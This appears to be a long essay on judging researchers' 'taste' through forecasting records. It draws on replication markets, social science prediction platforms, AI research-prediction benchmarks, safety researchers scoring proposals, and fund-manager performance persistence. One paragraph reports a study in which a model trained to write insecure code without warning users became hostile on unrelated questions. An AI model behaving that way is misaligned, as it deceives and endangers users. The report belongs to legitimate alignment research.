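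Researchers seem to predict less well when there is no earlier result to read. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports a market on 22 previously untested hypotheses from another DARPA program. There was little evidence that its 39 participants could predict the results, and one likely reason is that they had no original *p*-value to help them. Research taste is mostly needed at this stage, before anyone has a result. But the study is small, and surveys have sometimes predicted the results of new experiments more successfully.

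The good results also come mainly from groups. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' markets, an average of 40 to 48 people traded on each finding, so their individual errors could partly cancel out. A funder can learn from an accurate price that researchers in a field collectively know which of its findings are weak, but not whether any particular researcher knows. To judge individuals, the funder would need each person's own forecasts, which the surveys collect and which show how much people differ.

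Replication questions could still be useful for building an individual's record, because they concern other people's work and there are plenty of them. Liu and colleagues suggest extending them to AI research, where a paper can be checked by rerunning the original code, trying the method on new data, or writing a new implementation and testing that on new data. An alignment funder could ask researchers whether fifty published results on deception probes would hold on another model, then pay an engineer to test a random sample. The funder should include a language model's forecasts for comparison.

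Such a record would show whether a researcher can recognise a reliable result, which is only part of judging research. SCORE also examined whether findings hold up when the original analysis is repeated and when it is replaced with another reasonable one. The Center for Open Science reports that these qualities are only weakly related to each other and to replication, so skill at predicting one may not carry over to the others.

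These forecasters never had to judge whether a claim was worth testing. The market price for a study showing that people read familiar words faster than unfamiliar ones would be close to 1, and so would the price for thousands of equally safe claims that nobody needs.

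## Predicting the results of new social science experiments

Social scientists have also collected tens of thousands of forecasts of new experiments, made before any results were published. Some people have forecast many experiments, so the data show whether accurate forecasters stay accurate.

### Fifteen ways to get people to press buttons

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, collected forecasts of one large experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received a dollar for taking part. The workers were split into 18 groups, and one paragraph of the instructions gave each group a different reason to try hard. For example, some could earn a bonus for every hundred points, and others raised money for charity.

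The experts saw the average scores of three groups and forecast the scores of the other 15. The three groups had earned no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents per hundred points, respectively. Of 314 economists and psychologists invited, 208 gave complete forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope looked at the 15 results only after they had these forecasts. They promised five randomly chosen respondents $1,000 each, minus an amount that grew with the respondent's squared errors. They avoided a prize for the best forecaster because it could have encouraged people to take risks.

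The experts' average forecast missed by 93 points per treatment, or about 5% of the average score, and its correlation with the results was 0.77. A single expert typically missed by 169 points. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) tested a model that draws straight lines between the three known results, assuming that people respond only to how much they expect to earn per point. The model did at least as well as the experts, even though it leaves out almost everything behavioural economists study, including framing and risk aversion.

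### Why averaging helps

Two invented forecasters show how an average can beat nearly everyone who contributed to it.

| | True score | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 1,900 | 1,950 (off by 50) | 1,650 (off by 250) | 1,800 (off by 100) |
| Treatment 2 | 2,100 | 1,800 (off by 300) | 2,160 (off by 60) | 1,980 (off by 120) |
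| Average error | | 175 | 155 | 110 |

On each treatment, one of the two forecasters beats the average, but each also makes a large error that the other partly cancels, so the average has the smallest error overall. The real experts followed the same pattern. On a typical treatment, 37% of them beat the average forecast, but those who did were mostly different people each time.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, so adding more experts soon helps very little. The average error was 114 points for groups of five and 99 for groups of twenty. Going from one expert to five achieved about 72% of the improvement gained by going from one to all 208. Even the average of all 208 forecasts missed by more than 200 points on a treatment with very low pay.

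A funder can get most of this benefit by averaging the forecasts of five advisers. But if the alignment researcher were the only one of the five who liked her research direction, averaging would also remove most of her influence. The funder would need evidence that she is unusually accurate before giving her forecast extra weight.

### Expertise and accuracy

Her academic standing would not provide that evidence. In DellaVigna and Pope's data, full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics overall. The least-cited third of the experts was the most accurate. Behavioural economists did no better than other economists, and neither did experts who had written a paper on a treatment's subject. That last estimate was precise enough to rule out an improvement of 8 points, about 5% of the typical error.

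Prominent people didn't finish the survey faster than others, and the experts who spent longer on it were not reliably more accurate. This counts against the explanation that prominent people are busy and took less care.

Some general training did seem to help, because undergraduates, MBA students and especially online workers made larger errors than the experts. But these groups ranked the treatments just as well. In each group, an individual's forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results, which means getting about 64% of pairs of treatments in the right order if forecasts and results are roughly normally distributed. Averaging the forecasts raised the rank correlation to 0.83 for the experts, equivalent to about 82% of pairs, and to 0.95 for the online workers.

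The online workers had large errors mainly because they underestimated everyone's scores. A quarter of them put the average score at least 200 points too low. A funder deciding which of several treatments to test would care more about how the treatments rank, and so could have asked people with no training in economics on this task. The workers may have had an advantage, though, because they came from the same online labour market as the people in the experiment.

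### A hundred projects on one platform

All these forecasts concerned one simple task. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which grew out of the 2019 proposal in *Science*, covers a much wider range of studies, from saving water in Spain to guaranteed income in Chicago. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 projects.

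The average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger, but forecasters overestimated their size. Vivalt advises funders and researchers to cut forecast effects by about half, which changes how many people an experiment needs. Suppose forecasters expect a treatment to raise an outcome by 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment with 390 people in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the true effect is 0.1, the chance falls to about 29%, and getting back to 80% takes about 1,570 people per group.

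If one-half is the multiplier that minimizes the forecasts' average squared error, then the unadjusted forecasts do no better by that measure than predicting zero effect every time. The average squared error is a parabola in the multiplier, with its lowest point at one-half, so multipliers of 0 and 1 give the same error. The forecasts are useful only if the funder shrinks them first or uses them just to rank the treatments.

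DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were more accurate than non-academics, but that expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate. This seems to conflict with the earlier button-pressing experiment, in which more confident students and online workers had smaller errors.

The platform data help explain the result because they follow the same people across studies. Vivalt reports that people's forecasts were slightly more accurate when they felt more confident than usual. But some people were persistently overconfident, and they also made worse forecasts. For example, suppose Maria misses by 12 points when she is 40% confident and by 10 when she is 50% confident, while Tom misses by 22 points at 80% and by 20 at 90%. Each is more accurate when more confident, but Tom is less accurate than Maria despite being more confident.

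If the same is true of research taste, a funder could choose among the alignment researcher's ideas by how strongly she feels about each one, but he shouldn't use the strength of her feeling to choose between her and a colleague who sounds less certain.

### Whether accurate forecasters stay accurate

A track record is only useful if accuracy in one study predicts accuracy in the next. The button-pressing experiment is a first test, because each person forecast the results of 15 treatments. Non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on one simple payment treatment were on average 30 points more accurate on the others. For academic experts, the figure was only 9 points.

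DellaVigna and Pope also tried to identify "superforecasters" using measures of effort, confidence and accuracy on one treatment. On data they had not used to fit the selection formula, the top 20% of undergraduates and PhD students chosen this way were 15% more accurate than the academic experts. Selecting among the experts brought a smaller improvement. However, all the forecasts concerned the same button-pressing task.

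DellaVigna and Vivalt provide the more important evidence for a funder. They found that people's accuracy was substantially correlated across studies, and they identified a group of superforecasters. So at least some of the skill carries over between subjects as different as tax policy and mental health. They recommend giving the superforecasters' predictions more weight and shrinking the predicted effects.

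The funder still has to shrink their leads to allow for luck, and the earlier formula shows how quickly a longer record helps. If a lead on one question deserves a weight of *w*, then a lead averaged over *n* equally informative questions deserves

*nw* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*w*).

The 9 and 30 points from the button-pressing experiment give rough values for *w* of 0.09 and 0.30.

| Group | 1 question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
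|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Students and online workers | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

If an academic outscores her peers on ten questions, a funder should expect her to keep about half of that lead on later ones. Leads among students and online workers deserve more weight because ability seems to vary more within those groups. Applicants for alignment grants have already passed many of the same academic filters, so the first row is probably the better guide for them. These weights come from predictions about treatments within one experiment. If accuracy carries over less well from one study to another, the funder will need a longer record of predictions.

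Most forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform have short records. The platform counted more than 4,700 forecasters across its first 100 projects, and the World Bank's Development Impact blog put the number of completed surveys at almost 10,000, or about two per person. The platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025) ranks people by accuracy only if they have made at least ten numerical forecasts with known results, across at least five studies. For an academic, five studies may justify giving their record a weight of only about a third, so a high rank based on the minimum number of forecasts is weak evidence.

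Longer records are possible. By August 2025 the most active forecaster had made 647 predictions about 80 studies.

Experience alone doesn't seem to make people accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than other users, but repeat forecasters in general did not. The platform pays the panel and called it the "Superforecaster Panel", but that name isn't evidence that its members had already proved accurate. The World Bank blog describes them as academics who had committed to forecasting regularly.

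It is hard to tell how much the payment matters. Online workers' forecasts did not improve when DellaVigna and Pope offered them a larger and more certain reward for accuracy. Paying the panel may have helped mainly by attracting conscientious people and keeping them involved. DellaVigna (2025) publicised a new version of the panel, which offers $400 a year plus a $300 bonus for high accuracy.

The geopolitical tournaments described earlier give stronger evidence that top performers can stay on top. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that people in the top 2% of that project typically remained there. But Mellers (2015) attributes their continued success partly to motivation and the better working environment of their elite teams, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A funder who selects top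 performers without recreating those conditions may therefore find that their performance persists less than it did in the tournaments.

### When forecasters do poorly

Even experienced researchers can miss a large effect. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a study in which researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to strangers and counted how many were returned. Economists expected the money to make hardly any difference, predicting that people would return 69% of empty wallets, 69% of those containing $13 and 66% of those containing $94. The actual rates rose sharply with the amount of money, from 39% to 57% to 66%.

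Evans and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 104 papers, with more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. They checked whether forecasts picked the better of two policies that had been tested on the same outcome. They combined the forecasts in six ways, including the mean, the median and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy, and some of these methods beat random guessing. They also found that experimental results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero. This fits the platform's evidence that forecasters overestimate effects.

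The weakest results come from the market on 22 untested hypotheses in DARPA's Next Generation Social Science program, which tested competing theories of what motivates groups to innovate. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, counted a hypothesis as supported only if the effect was in the predicted direction and the Bayes factor was at least 10, meaning the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under its rival. A trader could correctly expect a small effect and still lose because the evidence was not strong enough.

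That strict threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the traders also bet on the size of each effect and did poorly at that too. Surveys of the same people didn't work well either. With 22 outcomes, the study had an 83% chance of finding at least suggestive evidence of a correlation if it was as strong as the one in the replication markets, so the failure is informative but far from conclusive. New designs are not always this hard to predict. Viganola and colleagues mention another project in which forecast and actual effect sizes in new studies had a correlation of 0.71.

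The DARPA traders had no original *p*-values to help them, and the program combined new experimental designs with theories that contradicted each other. DellaVigna and Pope's experts, by contrast, knew three results from the same task and could estimate the rest by comparison. A new alignment direction may be more like the DARPA program, in which case a researcher's good record of predicting small variations on familiar experiments would be weak evidence of how well they can judge the new direction.

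Language models could make it much cheaper to collect forecasts, as Evans and colleagues suggest, provided that the models haven't already seen the results.

### Reputation as a substitute for a record

Funders usually know researchers' reputations long before they have their forecasting records. DellaVigna and Pope asked their experts how accurate various groups would be. The experts expected highly cited colleagues to do significantly better than others and PhD students to do worse, and both expectations were wrong. These experts would probably have recommended the wrong people to a funder looking for good forecasters.

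For this kind of task, a short test is a better way to choose advisers than a list of publications. The 15 forecasts took the experts an average of 21 minutes. A funder could give the same questions to students and professors, then invite the more accurate forecasters to predict the results of further studies. The first scores would be provisional, especially for established academics, whose measured leads are the least reliable.

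The experts in this study didn't choose the treatments, so senior researchers may still have better research taste than their students. Some researchers may have many citations because they repeatedly chose important questions, even if they are no better than anyone else at predicting the answers.

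## Predicting AI experiments and judging alignment proposals

There is less evidence about forecasting in AI research than in social science, and the AI experts did worse. When Wen and colleagues asked AI researchers to predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of tests, their predictions were about as accurate as random guessing.

### Experts choosing between two ideas

The 25 experts worked on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and had written an average of 18.6 papers. Wen and colleagues divided them among five topics, including alignment, and gave the five experts on each topic the same 6 to 12 pairs of ideas. For each pair, experts spent about nine minutes reading summaries that left out the results and predicting which idea would win.

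| Forecaster | Accuracy | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 48.9% | 22 of 45 |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | 27 of 45 |
| Language model trained for the task | 64.4% | 29 of 45 |

The second row doesn't show that a few of the experts were skilled, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones after seeing the answers. If five people each guessed nine pairs by coin toss, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they shared a view of what works. Each expert's vote counts towards the majority, so five people guessing by coin toss would agree with theirs 69% of the time.

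Forty-five pairs are too few to rule out some skill. The 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the model. These pairs were also harder than usual, since the same model got 77% right on the full set of 1,585. Researchers would also think about an idea for longer than nine minutes before spending a year on it.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and connected to a search of older papers. Without the training, it was right only about half the time. The experts often chose the more mathematical idea even when it was the worse one, a mistake the trained model seemed to avoid.

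Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 35 unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about. About half came from a language model and half from NLP researchers, and experts spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Excluding ties left 33 comparisons between a new idea and a standard method, and the model predicted the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Nobody asked human experts to forecast these comparisons. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often the standard method won, so we can't tell whether the model did better than someone who always picked the standard method would have.

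In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising. They rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from their answers. People also tend to write papers about results that surprise them, so this case is weak evidence of how well researchers predict ordinary experiments.

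### What language models can predict now

Language models have improved a good deal since Wen and colleagues' test. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for small machine-learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. Five models then read the code and predicted each program's new score. The table covers the 269 changes that produced usable results.

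| Model | R² | Right direction | Multiply its predictions by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

R² is the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for, which was about half for Opus 5.5. If predictions and results roughly follow bell curves, the change Opus 5.5 ranks highest will on average bring √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best change available.

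The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the change a funder should expect for each unit of change a model predicts. It is R² divided by the slope of the paper's fitted line. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.80, so a predicted change of 1 unit corresponds to an expected change of 0.8. Like the social scientists, the models predicted effects that were too large, though by less. Bansal and colleagues conclude the opposite, that all the models underestimate large changes, because when a score moved by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted 1.2. Their comparison starts from the actual results, whereas a funder starts from the prediction. Even a well-calibrated forecaster appears to underestimate the largest results, because nobody could have foreseen all of their causes.

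The 82% is also less impressive than it looks. Bansal and colleagues wanted a mixture of good and bad results, so they asked for half the changes to make the score worse while still sounding reasonable. Someone who knew only which instruction the proposer had received would have predicted the direction correctly about 74% of the time. The five models weren't shown the instruction, but a change that its author expects to fail may be easy to recognise. In ordinary research every change is supposed to help, so the direction is probably harder to predict. Bansal and colleagues also ran each change only once, for at most 15 minutes, and had no human forecasters for comparison.

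Models predict much better when they can read a team's past results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model the records of earlier experiments in the same setting. The rank correlation between its predictions and the results rose from 0.51 to 0.77, averaged across five settings. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the worst model with the records (0.64) did better than the best model without them (0.62). Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

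A small model can also make these forecasts. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict which of two published ideas worked better. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without that training. But the training and test ideas came from many of the same leaderboards and years, so the test was easier than predicting what will work next year.

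### Agents forecasting their own experiments

In all these tests, someone else had already chosen the ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) came closer to a researcher's situation by giving six models a recent NLP paper and asking each to propose five small experiments. Before any experiment ran, the model set a threshold for success, gave the probability of passing it, and ranked its five ideas. A separate AI system then tried to run every experiment, regardless of rank. Repeating this for seven papers produced 415 experiments.

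The models' average Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate taken from the other papers, which gives a skill score of 0.20. Comparing the models' raw scores with each other is misleading because each model set its own thresholds.

| Model | Experiments that passed | Its Brier score | Score from stating that rate every time | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.25 |
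| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | −0.22 |

Astra's score is almost half of Fable's, but most of the difference is because Astra's thresholds were strict and its experiments seldom passed them. An experiment that usually fails is as easy to forecast as one that usually succeeds. Luna would have scored better if it had given every experiment a 29% chance.

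Kanke then gave a fresh copy of each model only the paper and the five written proposals. The fresh copies hadn't seen the code, searched the literature or designed the experiments, yet they scored about 0.198. The difference of 0.006 from the models that had designed the experiments could easily be chance. The average forecast of all six models scored 0.179, which was better than the designers' score. The fresh copies may have done about as well as the designers partly because each proposal had to be detailed enough for another system to carry out, so it contained most of what the designer knew. A human researcher who writes a precise forecast question gives away some of her advantage in the same way.

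The models' rankings were no more impressive. Three AI models, two of them also among the six being tested, judged which of the five experiments had turned out most valuable. The proposing model had ranked that experiment first 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the models tended to write down the obvious experiment first and then rank it first, and picking the first one written worked about as well. Their top choices also passed more often than their bottom choices (47% against 29%), so the rankings partly measured how confident the models were of success, which a funder could have read from the forecasts. No humans took part, and human researchers might have ranked the experiments better.

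### The model forecast as a rival

An alignment researcher with a Brier score of 0.19 on those 415 experiments would have beaten the base rate by 0.05, a large lead by the standards of most human forecasters. But a single language model that had read her proposals would have scored about the same for pennies per forecast. Her funder should compare her forecasts with a model's as well as with the base rate.

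If a researcher predicts results better than a model that has read only published work, the reason may just be that she has seen her own team's results from last month. If the model has also read the team's records, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, a lead suggests that she has learned something from experience that the records don't contain. This is much closer to what people mean by research taste. It is also a harder test, and she may need to answer several hundred independent questions to show a small lead over a good model.

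Even if her forecasts only score as well as the model's, they may still be useful. Suppose an experiment has a 60% chance of success, and she says 80% while the model says 40%. Each forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.28, but their average, 60%, matches the true chance and has an expected score of 0.24. So the funder should also check whether averaging her forecasts with the model's improves on the model alone. If she makes the same mistakes as the model, averaging won't help.

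Her record could also grow faster if she forecast cheap experiments run by AI agents. Kanke's agents spent about $15 on a set of five experiments, including the cost of thinking of them. At roughly $3 each, 84 experiments would cost about $260, and she could forecast all of them in a few weeks. Each of Kanke's experiments had to run within 45 minutes on one graphics processor, using models of at most 8 billion parameters. A test of a deception probe on a small model would probably fit those limits, but a funder needs little forecasting skill to decide whether to spend $3 and much more to judge the two-year project, which the agents can't run.

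### How far safety researchers agree about proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues asked safety researchers to compare research proposals, which is closer to deciding whether to start a two-year project. They recruited ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

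Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing a researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Those two hadn't taken part in the researcher's discussion, so their agreement with the researcher couldn't be just the result of one colleague persuading another.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
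|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't make the researchers agree more overall. Only the confident judgments improved, and the 68% comes from just 58 preferences, so it could be partly luck. Still, the result fits the evidence from social science that people are somewhat more accurate when they feel more confident than usual.

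To build a test for language models, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments that were made after discussion and whose two scores differed by at least 2 points. They also limited each proposal to ten comparisons, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. One researcher's preferences determined the "right" answer for 38 of the pairs, so the test depends heavily on that person's taste.

Most pairs combined proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore estimated agreement by drawing one score at random for each proposal from researchers in the opposing pairs. Suppose a researcher prefers A to B, and the others' scores are 4 and 2 for A and 3 and 2 for B. A scores higher in two of the four possible draws (4 against 3 and 4 against 2), B scores higher in one (2 against 3), and the tie (2 against 2) doesn't count, so the agreement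 is two-thirds. Across the 85 pairs that didn't end in ties, the average was 77%. Baig and colleagues' summary also gives a stricter figure of 83%, which uses only people who scored both proposals but covers just 50 pairs.

It would be a mistake to read the 77% as accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

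*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

The formula gives 77% agreement when *a* is 87%, but also when *a* is 13%, which would mean that both researchers usually prefer the worse proposal. If they share the same mistaken theory, they can agree completely and be wrong every time, so high agreement doesn't prove that they have taste. Low agreement doesn't prove that they lack it either, because their 53% agreement before discussion would be consistent with each being right 62% of the time.

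Experts' opinions of an idea can change once someone tries it. Kanke cites a study in which researchers at first rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but this advantage disappeared after other researchers carried out the ideas.

The best language model on the 92 pairs was Anthropic's Fable 5, which matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The other models ranged from 41% to 59%, and none was clearly better than guessing. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. On pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question shown and 47% without it. Baig and colleagues ran these tests before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so the best score may already be higher. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either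 direction.

The reasons for disagreement may be the most useful result for a funder who wants to use forecasts. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by cause. In 23%, the researchers mainly disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Forecasts could help with these, because someone could write a question and later find out who was right. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and no experiment could show which weights were right. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

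### Citations and what the field did next

Some benchmarks judge taste by what happened after the research came out, rather than by people's opinions. The one that separates strategic from tactical taste uses citation velocity. It ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months, and models have to predict the order. Anyone can check this outcome, but it measures how much other people wanted to use or discuss the work. The benchmark also leaves out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so a good paper on a neglected problem might not be in the ranking.

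*IdeaTaste* compares AI agents' research proposals with the choices of a whole field. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They measured how closely the proposals resembled papers that human researchers published between January and August 2026, and how closely those papers resembled each other. The proposals' similarity to the human papers in ideas was only 18% of the similarity among the human papers. The agents often found the same problems as the human researchers but seldom the same methods.

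Matching what a field does next shows that someone can anticipate its choices, which may be bad. The alignment researcher would score close to zero whether her direction was brilliant or hopeless, because almost nobody else is pursuing it. In Zhong and colleagues' results, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than the other five models tested, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, compared with an average of 38.5 for all six.

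Zhong and colleagues argue that unmatched proposals are weaker, not just ahead of their time. Eleven reviewers, who weren't told which documents came from AI, rated the unmatched AI proposals' expected chance of success at 47 out of 100, against 54 for the matched ones. But the overall ratings were almost the same, at 38 and 39. The reviewers correctly suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, which may have lowered their scores. AI agents' unusual ideas may also be weak for reasons that don't apply to an experienced researcher's.

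None of these benchmarks measures skill at choosing problems. *TASTE* is the most relevant, since its researchers had to weigh proposals with different goals, but it has no outcome to check their answers against. To get one, someone could carry out the proposals and have a panel compare the results. The researchers judged each proposal as a four-month project for two people, with $15,000 of computing per person per month, so running all 50 would take up to 100 people and $6 million of computing. A funder could start with a few pairs on which confident researchers disagreed, because those results would be the best evidence of whose taste to trust.

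## Whether success persists among venture capitalists and fund managers

Venture capitalists and fund managers already undergo a version of this test, because they invest based on judgments they often can't fully explain and their returns are eventually measured. The data cover thousands of funds over several decades, which makes them useful for studying persistence, the degree to which good past performance predicts good future performance.

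### How many good records luck produces

If 100 people with no skill each answer ten questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right, about five of them will get eight or more right, and those five will seem skilled to anyone who doesn't see the other scores. Each person's chance of scoring that high is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%.

Even if ten of the 100 can get 70% of such questions right, more than half of those who score eight or more will have been guessing. About four of the ten skilled people will score that high, and so will about five of the other 90. If all these high scorers answer another ten questions, they will average only about 5.9 right. This fall is called regression to the mean, and it happens even though nobody's judgment has got worse.

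A fair test of persistence therefore picks the winners in one period and measures them in the next.

### Mutual funds

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, applied this test to 1,892 US stock funds from 1962 to 1993. He included the nearly one-third that had closed by the end, because a list of surviving funds leaves out many of the bad records. Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year, then followed each group for another year. The group with the highest previous-year returns beat the group with the lowest by about 8 percentage points, down from 24 in the year used for sorting.

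Carhart could explain most of the gap of eight points a year by factors other than skill. The kinds of shares the funds held accounted for 4.6 points. Much of this was momentum, the tendency of shares that rose last year to keep rising for a while. The winning funds mostly happened to own last year's best shares and hadn't sold them yet, rather than following a momentum strategy. Fees accounted for another 0.7 points and trading costs for 1. Nearly all of the remaining 1.7 points came from the worst group, which lost more than its costs could explain.

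More than 80% of the funds in the top group dropped out of it the following year, compared with the roughly 90% expected by chance. Even this weak persistence may no longer exist. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, repeated the analysis and found no persistence outside Carhart's original data.

One year's returns are so noisy that a ranking based on them could miss real skill. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, therefore used the whole history of each of 3,156 funds between 1984 and 2006. They scored each fund by measuring how far it beat or trailed a mix of index portfolios with similar holdings, then dividing the difference by its standard error. To find the scores that luck alone would produce, they subtracted each fund's average advantage from its returns, which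 left no fund with a real advantage. They then drew months at random to create 10,000 artificial histories of the whole industry and recalculated the scores.

| Position among the funds | Simulated score, no real advantage | Actual score before fees | Actual score after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −1.72 | −2.34 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.01 |
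| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.47 |

Before fees, the best funds did better than expected from luck alone and the worst did worse, so a few managers probably have skill and a few probably lower their funds' returns. The evidence of skill isn't overwhelming, since about 8% of the simulations also produced a 95th percentile of 2.04 or more. After fees, only the top 2% or so of funds did as well as the simulated ones. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expect a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

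Their method may be too pessimistic about skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that it has trouble detecting skill even when some funds have plenty. A fund with a short history sometimes gets very few months in a simulation, which can produce a huge score by chance and make luck look more powerful than it is. A rival method from 2006 finds skill where none exists. When Harvey and Liu corrected the simulations, the evidence for skill fell between the two methods' results.

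The latest annual *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, tracks the funds that were in the top half of their category in 2021. By chance, 6.25% of them would stay there for all of the next four years. The actual figure was 7.9% for all US share funds and 4.5% for funds that buy shares in large companies.

Ganti and colleagues also compare whole five-year periods. Of 916 funds in the top half over 2016–2020, only 30% were in the top half over 2021–2025. They compare this with the 50% they would expect from chance, but 36% of the funds had closed, merged or changed style and so weren't ranked in the second period. Of the funds still ranked, 47% stayed in the top half. Past success was therefore almost useless for predicting later success, but it wasn't the bad sign that the 30% suggests.

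In the scorecard, 49% of large-company funds in the bottom quarter over 2020–2022 were in the top quarter over the next three years, compared with 6% of those that had started in the top quarter. This difference is too large to be luck. Funds in the same quarter probably held similar shares, so their rankings rose or fell together. The prediction records of researchers who share a theory could likewise reverse together when a new kind of model arrives.

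### Private equity and venture capital

Mutual funds may be a poor place to look for lasting success because anyone can add money to a fund that does well. The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors will do so until the fund is too big to beat the market, even if its manager is skilled. Fama and French's results contradict most of that theory's predictions, since the average fund trails the market after fees, but money moves more freely in mutual funds than in private equity. A private equity firm raises a fixed sum, buys stakes in companies, and returns the money as it sells them over many years. It usually raises its next fund several years after the last. Buyout funds buy established companies, and venture capital funds back young ones.

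*Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) found that returns persisted strongly from one fund to the next at the same firm, in a sample of 577 venture funds and 169 buyout funds. Investors already believed this, and the usual advice was to back firms whose last fund had finished in the top quarter.

That advice is hard to follow because a firm raises its next fund when the last one is only about halfway through its life, before anyone knows which quarter of the rankings it will finish in. In *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2020) tested persistence on 2,222 US funds that started between 1984 and 2014. They measured each earlier fund's performance both when the next fund was raised and by its final or latest result. The final or latest results confirmed the older findings. For example, nearly 45% of top-quarter venture funds had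 a successor in the top quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

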